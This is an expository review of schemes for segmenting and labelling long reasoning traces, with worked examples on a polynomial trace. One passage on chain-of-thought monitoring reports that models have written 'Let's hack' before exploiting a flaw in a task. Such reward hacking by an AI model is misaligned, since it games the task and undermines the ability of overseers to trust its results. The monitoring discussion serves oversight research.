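# Describing long reasoning traces across domains and models: why existing annotation schemes fall short

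## Long reasoning traces and the schemes used to describe them

A large language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write at length before it answers. It restates the problem, tries an approach, rechecks a result, and perhaps starts again. The text before the answer is its reasoning trace, also known as a long chain of thought. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning, which rewards good final answers. As Korbak, Balesni and colleagues explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), this training does not directly supervise the trace, which changes only as far as it helps the model reach a rewarded answer.

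The length of a trace depends on the model and the problem. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) reports traces averaging 144 sentences, or 4,208 tokens, from a mid-sized open model on ten hard mathematics questions. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) measured seven open reasoning models on 100 problems from the Omni-MATH benchmark. Their average response length, counting trace and answer together, ranged from about 8,800 to 12,900 tokens. GPT-4o, which answers without a long trace, averaged 690. Some traces are much longer. *ReasonOps* (Lee, Queen and Zou, 2026) describes traces of tens of thousands of tokens and allowed its twelve models up to 65,536, roughly the length of a short novel.

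Few people can read thousands of such texts, so researchers measure them instead, usually by whether the answer is right and how many tokens the whole text took. Li and colleagues object that these measures give little insight into how a model organises its work, or why a longer trace is often no better than a short one. At the other extreme, many interpretability methods examine the computation behind a single token. Bogdan and colleagues consider that too fine-grained for a model that reads thousands of its own earlier tokens. Both groups want a description at a level in between, in terms of moves such as planning, calculating and checking. Using such a description, Li and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, used about 10% of its tokens for verifying and 9% for exploring, compared with 5% and 3% for GPT-4o.

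People who oversee models also have a reason to want a labelling scheme. A chain-of-thought monitor automatically reads a model's trace and flags suspicious behaviour, so that a developer can block the response or examine it more closely. This sometimes works because models have written things like "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a task. Labels might help a monitor find the passages that deserve attention. But Korbak and colleagues warn that a trace is an incomplete record of the reasoning behind an answer, so labels that describe its text may not describe the model's computation.

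### An example trace

Lee, Queen and Zou print one trace short enough to follow from start to finish. R1-Distill-LLaMA-70B, a model that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output, had to find all integer roots of x⁴ + 5x³ + 9x² − x − 14 = 0, that is, all whole numbers that make the left side zero. In paraphrase:

1. It restates the task: find all the integer roots.
2. It recalls the rational root theorem, by which the numerator of any rational root divides the constant term and the denominator divides the leading coefficient.
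3. It concludes that the candidates are the factors of −14.
4. It tests 1. The sum 1 + 5 + 9 − 1 − 14 is 0, so 1 is a root.
5. It finds that −2 is another root.
6. It doubts its arithmetic and decides to double-check.
7. It recomputes the sum for 1 and gets 0 again.
8. It remembers that an equation of degree four should have four roots, and wonders whether the others are not integers or whether it missed something.
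9. It tries another approach and factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x³ + 6x² + 15x + 14).
10. It concludes that the only integer roots are 1 and −2.

The conclusion is right, because dividing the cubic by x + 2 gives x² + 4x + 7, which has no real roots. But Lee and colleagues list the trace as incorrect without giving a reason.

### Four choices

An annotation scheme is a set of rules for dividing a trace into units, labelling the units and, in some schemes, linking them. Its designer has to make four decisions.

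An annotation scheme defines its units, the pieces of text that each receive one label, and its labels, which name what a unit does. A unit may be a paragraph, a sentence or a clause. Step 4 contains a calculation and a conclusion drawn from it. A sentence-level scheme can label the two separately, but a paragraph-level scheme allows only one label for both. The choice of labels also matters, because Step 6 could be labeled "verifying", "doubting" or "backtracking", and each label would group it with different steps.

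A relation is a link between two units, such as "is inferred from" or "contradicts". For example, step 7 of a trace might repeat the sum in step 4 to check it, and step 9 might respond to a worry raised in step 8. Many schemes don't record relations. They output only a sequence of labels, which doesn't show that step 7 checks step 4.

Finally, schemes differ in who or what applies the rules. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models*, trained people to label 38 traces by hand and then tested whether language models could take over. In other work, a language model does all the labelling, or a simple program looks up the opening words of each unit in a list.

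### Rigid, and not expressive enough

A scheme is rigid if it stops working when the wording, the domain or the model changes. Suppose a scheme labels every sentence that begins with "Wait" as doubt. It catches step 6, which begins that way in the original. But another model might write "Hold on, is that sum right?" at the same point, and the scheme would miss it.

A scheme is not expressive enough if it gives the same description to reasoning that differs in ways that matter. For example, a scheme with a single label for checking would apply it both to "Adding again gives 51, as before" in one trace and to "Adding again gives 51, not 41, so the total above is wrong" in another, although only the second check rejects an earlier step.

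Which differences matter depends on what the labels are for. Linguists who study ordinary prose separate relations such as cause, explanation and summary. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) deliberately combine these into one broad relation, "infer", in *ReasoningFlow*, a scheme that links steps into a graph. They argue, in part, that anyone checking whether the reasoning holds would treat all of these relations the same way.

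### What extra labels cost

The natural way to make a scheme more expressive is to add labels, for example by splitting "check" into "confirm" and "correct". This can make the scheme less reliable, because each new label adds a boundary that two annotators may draw in different places.

Measuring that price takes some care, because annotators agree partly by luck. Two people who choose evenly at random between two labels will agree half the time; with three labels, a third of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

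κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. In an example from *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008), two annotators agree on 70 of 100 utterances. Given how often each of them uses each label, they would agree on 54 by chance, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35. A related measure, alpha, compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. Common minimum thresholds are 0.67 and, more strictly, 0.80. Even a high value shows only that the annotators understand the rules alike, because, as Artstein and Poesio point out, two observers may share a prejudice and both be wrong.

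The general evidence that finer schemes lower agreement between annotators is fairly good. *What Determines Inter-Coder Agreement in Manual Annotations?* (Bayerl and Paul, 2011) pooled 96 studies of word meanings and speech transcription and found that the number of categories was one of seven factors that influenced agreement. It cites a review of word-meaning studies in which agreement reached at most 90% for coarse distinctions and 67–80% for fine ones. These are raw percentages, though, so some of the gap arises because annotators agree by chance more often when there are fewer categories.

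For reasoning traces, using fewer labels does not always improve agreement. Lee, Queen and Zou grouped recurring phrases into six to eleven labels and compared the results with a language model's judgements. Kappa peaked at 0.693 with seven labels and dropped to 0.558 with eleven, but nine labels did better than eight. In the study of 38 hand-labelled traces, Li and colleagues used three labels for paragraphs and seven for sentences. With their written guidebook, GPT-4.1 matched the human label for 74% of paragraphs and 68% of sentences. Without it, the model matched 44% of paragraphs and 60% of sentences, so clear instructions evidently mattered more than the number of labels.

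A short list of labels does not guarantee agreement either. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) asked two annotators to sort 68 short traces by style of reasoning into four categories: formal, everyday, mixed and undetermined. Kappa was 0.29 for the reasoning model's traces and 0.15 for those of a comparable model without reasoning training. Most of the disagreement was between "formal" and "mixed". The annotators had also noted separately whether each trace contained explicit logical expressions and explicit everyday cues. When Ozeki and colleagues rebuilt the categories from these simpler notes, kappa rose to 0.48 for the reasoning model, but only to 0.19 for the other. Agreement was low partly because one label had to sum up a whole trace containing several kinds of signal. Adding labels can also reduce reliability, but good rules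 can limit this. In ReasoningFlow, people choosing among eight labels for individual steps reached an alpha above 0.8.

Annotators can also agree perfectly on labels that are useless. One test of usefulness is whether the labels predict something of interest, such as whether the final answer is correct. The usual score is the AUC (area under the curve), which here is the probability that a predictor built on the labels scores a randomly chosen correct trace higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUC of 0.7 means the predictor ranks the correct trace higher in 70% of such pairs, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

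### The complaint against earlier schemes

In ReasonOps, published in May 2026, Lee, Queen and Zou criticize earlier ways of annotating traces as "either too rigid or not expressive enough" to capture features across domains and models. They don't define either term, but they do identify the work they are criticizing. Some earlier researchers used vocabularies fixed in advance. Others, including Bogdan and colleagues, divided traces into what ReasonOps calls arbitrary syntactic units, such as sentences. Li, Zhang and colleagues used labels specific to one domain. ReasonOps instead derives its labels from phrases that recur across many traces.

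One scheme can have several of these three faults. *Thought Anchors* has both sentence units and a fixed list of eight labels, and Li, Zhang and colleagues also apply labels from a fixed list.

| Scheme | Unit | Labels | Relations | Annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, episodes of problem solving | Paragraph and sentence | 3 and 7 | None | Trained people; language models tested as substitutes |
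| Bogdan and colleagues, *Thought Anchors* | Sentence | 8 | One kind, a measured influence | Language model |
| Lee and colleagues, *ReasonOps* | Stretch of text from one recurring sentence opening to the next | 7 | None | Program, by lookup |
| Lee and colleagues, *ReasoningFlow* | Sentence or clause | 8 | 14 | People for 31 traces, language models for 1,260 |

The criticism that existing schemes are domain-specific has the most support. Li, Zhang and colleagues took their labels from Alan Schoenfeld's theory of how people solve mathematics problems, and tested them on one model, DeepSeek-R1, with questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. They name this narrow scope as their main limitation. The follow-up by Li, Fan and colleagues covered 15 models but only mathematics. Still, labels such as "read", "plan" and "verify" are not particularly mathematical, and whether they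 would fail on a chemistry question remains to be tested.

Calling the choice of sentences arbitrary is harder to defend. Bogdan and colleagues chose sentences because they are more coherent than tokens, often coincide with the steps a language model lists when asked, and are less likely than paragraphs to combine several steps. ReasonOps also depends on sentences, since its units can begin only where a sentence begins, and Lee and colleagues concede that they cannot label anything smaller.

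ReasonOps also offers little direct evidence against earlier schemes. It compares its labels with other ways of predicting correct answers, including trace length, a count of units that begin with "wait", and a model judging its own work, but not with any of the schemes it criticises. Its criticism is a plausible reading of the literature, but nobody had yet tested it directly.

ReasonOps lists a 2025 preview of ReasoningFlow among the works that rely on syntactic units. In the full version, which followed in June 2026, Lee and colleagues make a similar case against other schemes, including *Thought Anchors*. They write that earlier schemes either lack expressive labels for the relations between steps or link only whole paragraphs, which is too coarse to show a model correcting itself mid-argument. They want an expressive scheme that people can apply consistently. They also consider sentences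 too coarse, giving the example "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check", where the first half draws a conclusion and the second half plans a check on it.

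## Dividing a trace into units

The sentence "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" contains both a result and a plan to check it. A scheme that gives each sentence one label can record only one of these, and adding labels to the scheme doesn't help because the sentence can still have only one. Sentence-level units also cause problems for links between steps. ReasoningFlow has a "verify" relation from a result to the plan to check it, but a sentence-level scheme would have to link this sentence to itself.

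Dividing a trace too finely usually does less harm than dividing it too coarsely. An analyst can join neighbouring units that have the same label, but cannot tell from a single label that a unit contained two functions.

*TRACES* (2026), which tags steps so that a model can stop reasoning early and save money, surveys ways of dividing a trace and finds no consensus on what a step is. Splitting by paragraph seems to be the most common.

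### Blank lines

The simplest method starts a new unit wherever the model left a blank line. This takes almost no work and requires no knowledge of the model or the subject. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) write in *Reasoning Jury* that the vast majority of published work does this. Their system uses several language models to find errors in a trace, and it needs numbered steps so that each model can identify where an error occurs.

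The method became standard without much testing. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses it but concedes that direct evidence for any way of dividing traces is limited. It cites PRM800K as support, but that 2023 dataset, in which people graded solutions line by line, predates today's long reasoning traces.

Later tests suggest that blank lines are much better places to divide a trace than points inside a step, but that most blank lines don't mark a shift in the reasoning. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (Hwang, Yun and colleagues, 2026) reports two sets of measurements, which found shifts at 33.5% and 28.0% of blank lines, compared with 2.5% and 1.0% of points inside a step.

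Paragraphs also sometimes combine functions. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) labelled paragraphs with seventeen kinds of mental process; 82.2% received exactly one label and about 16% received two. Combining functions is the more serious error, though its measured frequency depends on the list of labels. With three labels, fewer paragraphs would count as mixed.

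Wang and colleagues point out that splitting a trace at blank lines can break up a piece of code, a derivation that runs over several lines, or a list of cases. The method also finds no boundaries when a model separates its thoughts with single line breaks. Wang and colleagues therefore cut at a blank line only if the text before it ends in a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark. For the first, rough cut in ReasoningFlow, Lee and colleagues require a full stop before the blank line and a capital letter after it. Both rules keep most equations and code together, but they miss real boundaries when a model ends a step with a formula and no punctuation.

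### Cue words

Another approach cuts at words that often signal a change in the reasoning. *Structured Thoughts for Improved Reasoning and Context Pruning* (Sarwar, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) splits a million mathematical traces at phrases such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Let me try again", which gives an average of 7.34 units per trace, each about 689 tokens long. Wang and colleagues cut at punctuation and blank lines and got steps averaging 85 tokens. Differences in the models and problems may explain part of the gap, but the word "step" is used for very different amounts of text.

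Sarwar and colleagues called their cuts a rough heuristic. Their results suggest that rough cuts are good enough when the full text of each unit stays in the model's context, but may not be when it is deleted. They added a short summary after each unit and trained models on the result. One model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 71.0, with ordinary traces, to 73.6. When they deleted each unit from the model's context after the model had summarized it, the score fell to 67.2. One explanation they offer is that some cuts fell in the middle of a step, so the model lost half-finished work. Poor summaries could also explain the drop, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

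The choice of cue words strongly affects how many units a trace is divided into. When *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) replaced one published list of cue words with another and changed nothing else, the average number of units per trace rose from 22.5 to 33.5.

The most detailed test of cue words comes from Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*. Their program cuts at markers such as "So", "Wait", "However" and "Therefore", then joins any piece shorter than 100 characters to the next one. They ran it on 545 traces from a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, answering graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark. The program produced an average of 62.1 units per trace. Banfi and colleagues compared these with the boundaries that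 GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, drew in the same traces:

- 91.5% of the program's units matched.
- 8.4% were too long and needed a further cut.
- Fewer than 0.1% were cut too finely.
- In 86.7% of traces, at most a tenth of the units were wrong.

The high agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-5 Mini produced the reference boundaries and also helped choose the program's cue words, so the two were not independent. Neither the program's boundaries nor the reference was compared with boundaries drawn by people. Nearly all the errors were missing boundaries, which left about five overlong units in a typical trace, and nobody can repair these errors after labelling.

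The evidence across domains is weaker. Banfi and colleagues argue that the program stays reliable on the MATH500 benchmark because models surround their derivations with prose containing the same markers, but they support this with an example rather than a measured rate. They did not test the program on code. They also built a separate list of markers for each model and warn that the list and the 100-character limit may need adjusting for new models and datasets.

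Before settling on cue words, they tried to find boundaries by meaning. They converted each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and tried several ways of grouping the sentences. The groups often followed sentence length and recurring phrases more than the reasoning, and none of the methods gave stable boundaries.

Some researchers combine methods. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) first splits a trace at blank lines, then splits long paragraphs at sentence boundaries next to words such as "Wait" or "Therefore", and joins any piece shorter than 12 words to the one before. This limits very long and very short units, but requires researchers to choose more settings.

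### Sentences and clauses

Bogdan and colleagues chose sentences partly to avoid such mixing. Chen and colleagues split 100 of their traces into both paragraphs and sentences. The share of units with a single label rose from 73.2% for paragraphs to 89.0% for sentences, but there were 1.63 times as many units to label. Their main findings about the models' behaviour stayed broadly the same. Paragraphs may therefore be good enough for studying overall tendencies, though the extra labelling is easier to justify when tracing how a particular error was caught.

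Sentences can also be too small. *TRACES* objects that a step in mathematics often takes several sentences. And equations don't always form sentences. A calculation set out over three lines may contain no full stop, so a program that splits text at full stops will attach all three lines to whatever comes next.

ReasoningFlow divides a sentence when two of its clauses serve different functions. This requires judgement, and there is little evidence on how well people agree on where to divide. One of the researchers divided all 31 hand-labelled traces before the annotators received them, so the high agreement reported for ReasoningFlow covers labels and links, not boundaries.

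### Boundaries drawn by a language model

A language model can divide a trace using instructions that a simple program could not follow. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) instructs the model to start a new unit wherever the kind of thinking changes, regardless of punctuation, so a unit may be one clause or several sentences. A phrase such as "Let me" goes in the same unit as the operation it introduces.

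The main danger of having a model divide a trace is that it may rewrite the text. Wang and colleagues rejected the method partly for this reason, and partly because a model that divides the same trace twice may put the boundaries in different places. Lee and colleagues had the first problem when they automated ReasoningFlow. The pieces often differed from the original, usually in their spaces or mathematical symbols, and some were more than 10,000 characters long. They now cut the trace into paragraphs by rule, ask the model to divide those further, and use a matching algorithm to align altered pieces with the original text.

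Other researchers try to prevent the alterations. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) instructs the model to divide the trace so that the pieces, joined in order, reproduce every character. The instruction doesn't guarantee this, but a program can check it. *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026) uses software to feed the original text to the model piece by piece, and the model chooses only whether to place a marker between one piece and the next. Each choice takes a single token, so the method needs little compute. The model can't alter the text this way, but it can still put boundaries in the wrong places.

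Lee and colleagues also compared their automatic boundaries with human ones. In 95.6% of the mismatches, either the language model or the human split a sentence that the other left whole. The model made the extra split in 64.2% of these cases, so it tended to err in the less harmful direction. Lee and colleagues judged from examples that the mismatches hardly changed the overall structure of the graph, but they didn't measure the effect.

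Using a language model also costs money. Lee and colleagues spent about $2,600 annotating 1,260 traces, or roughly $2 each, which covered labels and links as well as boundaries.

### One trace, cut four ways

In ReasonOps, Lee and colleagues print the polynomial trace as 18 sentences, without the original line breaks. The count below for splitting at blank lines therefore assumes a plausible layout, with one paragraph for each stage: restating the task, recalling the theorem, testing candidates, rechecking, worrying about missing roots, and factoring.

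| Where to cut | Units | What one label per unit would hide |
|---|---|---|
| Blank lines | 6 | The difference between calculating a sum and concluding that 1 is a root |
| "Wait" and "Hmm" | 4 | Nearly everything between recalling the theorem and finding both roots, which becomes one unit |
| The same words, plus "So" and "Therefore" at the start of a sentence | 8 | The difference between worrying about missing roots and factoring the polynomial |
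| Sentences | 18 | The doubt or the new plan in "maybe I missed something, so let me try another approach" |
| Clauses | 22 | Little about function, but a single recheck is now spread over four units |

ReasonOps itself, with its recurring sentence openings, makes 14 units.

The clause count depends on judgement. It splits four sentences that contain both a reason and a conclusion, or both a doubt and a plan. A stricter annotator might also separate "Substituting:" and "Starting with x=1:" from the sums that follow them, for a total of 24 clauses.

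Merging short units can undo correct splits. The eight-unit version correctly separates "So x=1 is a root" and "So x=-2 is another integer root" from the doubt that follows. Both are short enough that a 100-character rule like the one Banfi and colleagues use would merge them with that doubt. The two results and the decision to recheck them would then share a label, which is the same problem as in the sentence about 17, but on a larger scale.

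### How layout can look like a difference in reasoning

Suppose a second model writes the same 18 sentences, but gives each sentence about the theorem and the tests its own paragraph. Cutting at blank lines now produces 12 units instead of 6. One unit is a recheck in both versions, so the share of units that are rechecks falls from 17% to 8%. A researcher comparing the two models would wrongly conclude that the second checks its work half as often.

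Wang and colleagues similarly warn that the number of errors per step in their own results depends on how finely the program cuts the trace. Code and equations make this worse because models lay them out differently. One model may put each line of a derivation in its own paragraph, while another writes the whole derivation in a single line. If a program cuts at cue words, writing style also affects the division. A terse model that writes "Check: 51" may get no boundary before its check, so it appears to reason in fewer, longer steps and to check itself less.

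Limits on the number of units can also distort comparisons. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) cuts at blank lines but allows at most 100 units per trace, to limit computation. In a trace with 140 units, it joins 80 of them into 40 pairs and leaves the other 60 unchanged. Models that write longer traces therefore get coarser units.

Counting tokens instead of units, as Li and colleagues did when comparing DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, removes part of the problem. In the example above, the recheck takes up the same share of the tokens however many paragraphs the surrounding text is split into. But token counts can't separate two functions that share a unit, and they give a check more weight when a model writes out every line than when it does the same check in a few symbols.

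## Choosing the labels in advance

Once a trace is divided into units, each unit needs a label. Many researchers choose the list of labels before they annotate anything, and often borrow it from studies of how people think. The methods of early 2025 were simpler and did not divide the trace. They either counted words or asked a language model whether a response contained certain behaviours.

### Counting words

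The developers of DeepSeek-R1 counted ten words as signs of reflection: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), which reran several of these older measures, notes that the original counts were not adjusted for length. Longer traces contain more of almost every word, so a rising count may only mean that the traces got longer.

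Researchers also had no agreed list of words or patterns to look for. *Inherited, Not Invented* describes other projects that variously used five patterns, seven keywords, 17 words or 35 markers. One published dictionary of hedging and checking words doesn't contain "wait".

Which words are counted can decide which model looks more reflective. *Pensez* (2025) counted reflection words in the output of a French-English model of that name and of a DeepSeek model. Pensez used "wait" and "alternatively", each followed by a comma, a total of 2,639 times, and DeepSeek 3,070 times. But Pensez also wrote "however" with a comma 514 times and DeepSeek only twice. Adding it puts Pensez ahead, by 3,153 to 3,072. Most of these words came from incorrect responses, including 87% of the "wait" count for Pensez and 93% for DeepSeek. Hard problems tend to produce both longer traces and more wrong answers, so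 this doesn't show that hesitating causes mistakes.

A word can also have several functions, which a word count doesn't distinguish. The annotation guide that Li, Fan and colleagues wrote for their eight-label scheme, described below, lists "wait" under four labels. On its own, it is a pause. "Wait, but maybe" introduces a new idea, "Wait, we don't know" begins a check, and "Wait, the problem says" returns to the question.

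*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Yeo, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which ReasonOps lists among the works with a vocabulary fixed in advance, reports that base models can already correct errors before reinforcement learning. It concludes that measuring how such abilities emerge "requires a nuanced approach". If a model writes "wait" more often after training, it may be using an existing skill more, or it may only have learned to write the word.

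### Asking whether a behaviour is present

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, looked for behaviours instead of words. To learn why reinforcement learning helps some models much more than others, they trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Both models were poor at it initially, but by the end of training Qwen's accuracy was about 60% and Llama's about 30%.

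To explain the gap, they had GPT-4o-mini search the models' output for four behaviours:

- **Verification:** checking an intermediate result.
- **Backtracking:** explicitly revising an approach after detecting an error.
- **Subgoal setting:** breaking the problem into smaller steps.
- **Backward chaining:** working back from the desired result to what it requires.

Qwen showed more of all four behaviours before training began. Gandhi and colleagues then gave Llama a little extra training on examples that contained these behaviours, and it went on to match Qwen. Examples with wrong answers worked as well as those with right ones. Examples with empty or filler reasoning didn't help, and accuracy stayed at about 30–35%. So even four labels, applied by a cheap model, were enough to identify something that mattered for training.

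Gandhi and colleagues say that their list of behaviours isn't exhaustive. They chose these behaviours partly because they are easy to identify, and they suggest that a longer list could include making analogies and judging one's own knowledge. They also noticed that Qwen first checked its work with written remarks like "8*35 is 280 which is too high", but later tried one combination after another until it reached the target. A classifier that looks for written checks would find less verification in the later traces, although the model was still rejecting wrong candidates.

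Other researchers soon reused the list, but not always with the same definitions. For Gandhi and colleagues, backtracking requires an error. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025), which used the four behaviours as a baseline, also counts returning to an earlier stage to explore an alternative. In the polynomial trace, the model has not found a mistake but decides to try another approach because it might have missed something, which is backtracking only under the wider definition. *Apriel-Reasoner* added "forward reasoning" and "other" so that every step could have a label.

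Researchers also count behaviours differently. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) extended the list to six behaviours and counted each at most once per response, so a response with one check scored the same as a response with forty. Counting every occurrence fixes that but still ignores order. Two traces can each contain two verifications and one backtrack even though one model checks a result, finds a mistake, backtracks and checks the new result, while the other abandons a correct approach for no reason and then checks its final answer twice.

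Frequency is also a poor guide to what the behaviour achieves. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) used a classifier to label reflective steps in traces from four models. These steps often made up about a third of the total or more, but their frequency didn't reliably follow the difficulty of the problem. *First Try Matters* (2025) located each candidate answer in traces from eight models on five mathematics benchmarks. It found that training on data rich in reflection improved accuracy by making the first answer right more often, not by helping models correct wrong answers. Accuracy and the number of checks could therefore rise together even if the checks corrected nothing.

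### Schoenfeld's episodes

Alan Schoenfeld's theory of mathematical problem solving, published in 1985, treats the order of a solver's moves as central. As Li, Fan and colleagues recount, it came from hundreds of hours of video of students and mathematicians who thought aloud while they worked on unfamiliar problems. Knowing more mathematics did not by itself separate the better solvers from the rest. How they managed what they knew also mattered. Schoenfeld described each attempt as a sequence of episodes, and the theory now has seven kinds:

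- **Read:** taking in or restating the question.
- **Analyze:** recalling relevant theory and drawing firm inferences, without concrete calculation.
- **Plan:** announcing the next step or the whole strategy.
- **Implement:** carrying out the plan, for example by calculating.
- **Explore:** trying out tentative ideas without committing to them.
- **Verify:** judging whether a result or method is right.
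- **Monitor:** pausing or commenting on progress, as in "Hmm" or "Let me think".

The first six are the original ones, and "Monitor" came later.

Li, Zhang and colleagues were the first to label reasoning traces this way. They published the labelled traces, their guidebooks and an analysis of which episodes tend to follow which. In December 2025, Li, Fan and colleagues released ThinkARM, a much larger follow-up covering 410,991 sentences from 15 models' 1,500 responses to Omni-MATH problems. People labelled 7,067 of the sentences. GPT-5, which agreed with the human labels more closely than the three other models tried, labelled the whole set. For each sentence, GPT-5 received the problem and the preceding text with its labels, and had to give a reason for its choice.

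Models learn to finish with an answer in a prescribed format, and Schoenfeld's theory had no episode for that. Li, Fan and colleagues therefore added an eighth label, "Answer", to the seven episodes. It applies to sentences that state a solution to the whole problem, whether final or provisional.

They then looked at when each label occurs in a trace, and found three phases:

1. At the start, the model reads, analyses and plans. Reading drops off quickly, while analysis and planning fade more slowly. Exploration also comes mostly early.
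2. In the middle, implementation peaks.
3. Towards the end, verification increases and monitoring, which was also common at the start, returns. The answer follows.

Li, Fan and colleagues call this pattern a "heartbeat". Their guidebook tells the annotator that "Read" is usually the initial phase and that answers often come at the end, so those parts of the pattern are expected. The middle peak in implementation and the steady rise in verification are more informative, because the definitions don't require them. But each curve only shows how one label's tokens are distributed across the trace, so a late rise in verification doesn't mean that verification takes up most of the ending.

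The comparison between reasoning models and others is stronger evidence that the labels capture something. It uses each label's share of the tokens:

| Models | Analyze | Implement | Explore | Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open reasoning models, trace and answer | 25–31% | 34–38% | 9–14% | 9–12% |
| Five models without a long trace | 13–23% | 41–66% | 0.2–2.6% | 3–5% |
| Three closed reasoning models, final response only | 23–32% | 35–52% | 0.4–1.0% | 4–7% |
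| Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on | 26% | 37% | 12% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched off | 13% | 66% | 1% | 3% |

The two Qwen3-32B rows, also included in the groups above them, are the cleanest comparison because the underlying model is the same. With reasoning switched on, the model wrote about five times as much text overall, but its exploration grew from 26 to 1,495 tokens per response, so the extra length was not just more calculation.

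The order of behaviours also differs, which a count of behaviours could not have shown. Long traces often alternate between exploring and monitoring, or go from verifying back to exploring, while responses from ordinary models mostly move straight towards implementation.

The labels describe only the text that a researcher can see, and just seven of the 15 models provided a full trace. The closed models are reasoning models, but their developers hide the traces, and the visible responses contain as little exploration as those of models that don't reason at length.

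A model's profile also depends on the problem. On 50 problems from GSM8K, an easier set of school-level word problems, Qwen3-32B with reasoning spent 56% of its tokens on verification, while DeepSeek-R1 spent 8%. On Omni-MATH the two were almost equal, at 11% and 10%. Anyone claiming that one model "checks more" than another therefore needs to specify the problems.

All of these problems are mathematical, and some of the rules assume math. The guidebook describes "Implement" as doing the math and separates it from "Analyze" by whether there is a concrete calculation. A trace about a contract or a moral dilemma may contain no calculation, so much of the problem-solving could be labeled "Analyze". The boundary between the two most common labels might therefore not work outside math.

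### The polynomial trace in eight episodes

Applying ThinkARM's guidebook to the 18 sentences of the polynomial trace gives these labels:

| Sentence | What it does | Label | Also defensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Restates the task | Read | |
| 3 | Remembers that the rational root theorem can help | Analyze | |
| 4 | Tries to recall how the theorem works | Monitor | Analyze |
| 5–6 | States the theorem and infers the candidates | Analyze | |
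| 7 | Decides to start with 1 and −1 | Plan | |
| 8–9 | Computes the sum for 1 and concludes that 1 is a root | Implement | |
| 10 | Concludes that −2 is a root | Implement | |
| 11 | Decides to double-check | Verify | |
| 12 | Recomputes the sum for 1 | Verify | Implement |
| 13 | Confirms the result | Verify | |
| 14 | Objects that there should be four roots | Analyze | Verify |
| 15 | Suggests that the others aren't integers | Explore | Analyze |
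| 16 | Worries about a mistake and turns to another approach | Explore | Verify or Plan |
| 17 | Factors the polynomial | Implement | |
| 18 | Gives 1 and −2 as the only integer roots | Answer | |

Five of the 18 sentences have a second plausible label. Sentence 12 repeats the calculation in sentence 8, so its wording suggests "Implement", and only the context shows that it is a check. People labelled 1,148 sentences "Verify", and GPT-5 labelled 89 of those "Implement". Sentence 14 states a fact about equations of degree four, which is analysis, but the model uses the fact to question its result. Sentence 16 combines a doubt with a new plan.

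The trace has between two and five sentences of verification, or 11% to 28% of its sentences, depending on how an annotator labels sentences 12, 14 and 16. Over thousands of sentences, some of these differences may cancel out, but they won't if one annotator always resolves the same doubt in the same direction.

Some cases are clear only because of their wording. Sentence 7 counts as a plan because it begins "Let me start with". If the model had written "Let's test x = 1", the label would have been "Verify", because the guidebook lists "let's test" under that label. The guidebook also isn't fully consistent, since it assigns sentences beginning "Let's denote" to "Analyze" in one place and the setting of basic notation to "Implement" in another.

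The labels don't show whether a sentence has visible support, which a reader checking the solution would want to know. Sentences 9 and 10 both receive "Implement", but only sentence 9 has any visible support, because the trace shows a calculation for the root 1 and none for −2.

### Broader lists

Three other schemes borrow from wider studies of thinking and learning. The largest is by Kargupta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*. They drew 28 elements from cognitive science and arranged them in four groups:

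- four properties that sound reasoning should keep throughout, such as logical coherence;
- five kinds of self-management, such as choosing a strategy or recognising what one doesn't know;
- seven ways to organise knowledge, for example as a hierarchy, a chain of causes or a layout in space;
- twelve operations, including verification, backtracking and abstraction.

They marked where these elements occurred in about 170,000 traces from 17 models that worked with text, images or audio, and in 54 recordings of people thinking aloud. People more often organised a problem into levels and monitored their own progress, while models relied more on reasoning forward step by step from the known facts. The gap was widest on problems without a clear procedure or a single right answer, such as dilemmas. On those problems, models used a narrower range of elements, although a wider range was associated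 with success.

Kargupta and colleagues then tried prompting models to follow the sequences of elements associated with success. For dilemmas, successful traces from DeepSeek-R1 tended to start by assessing what the model knew, then build a hierarchy, then split up the problem. The prompting raised performance on complex problems by up to 60% according to the abstract, or 66.7% according to the introduction. These figures are best cases, not averages, but they suggest that the elements describe something that affects performance.

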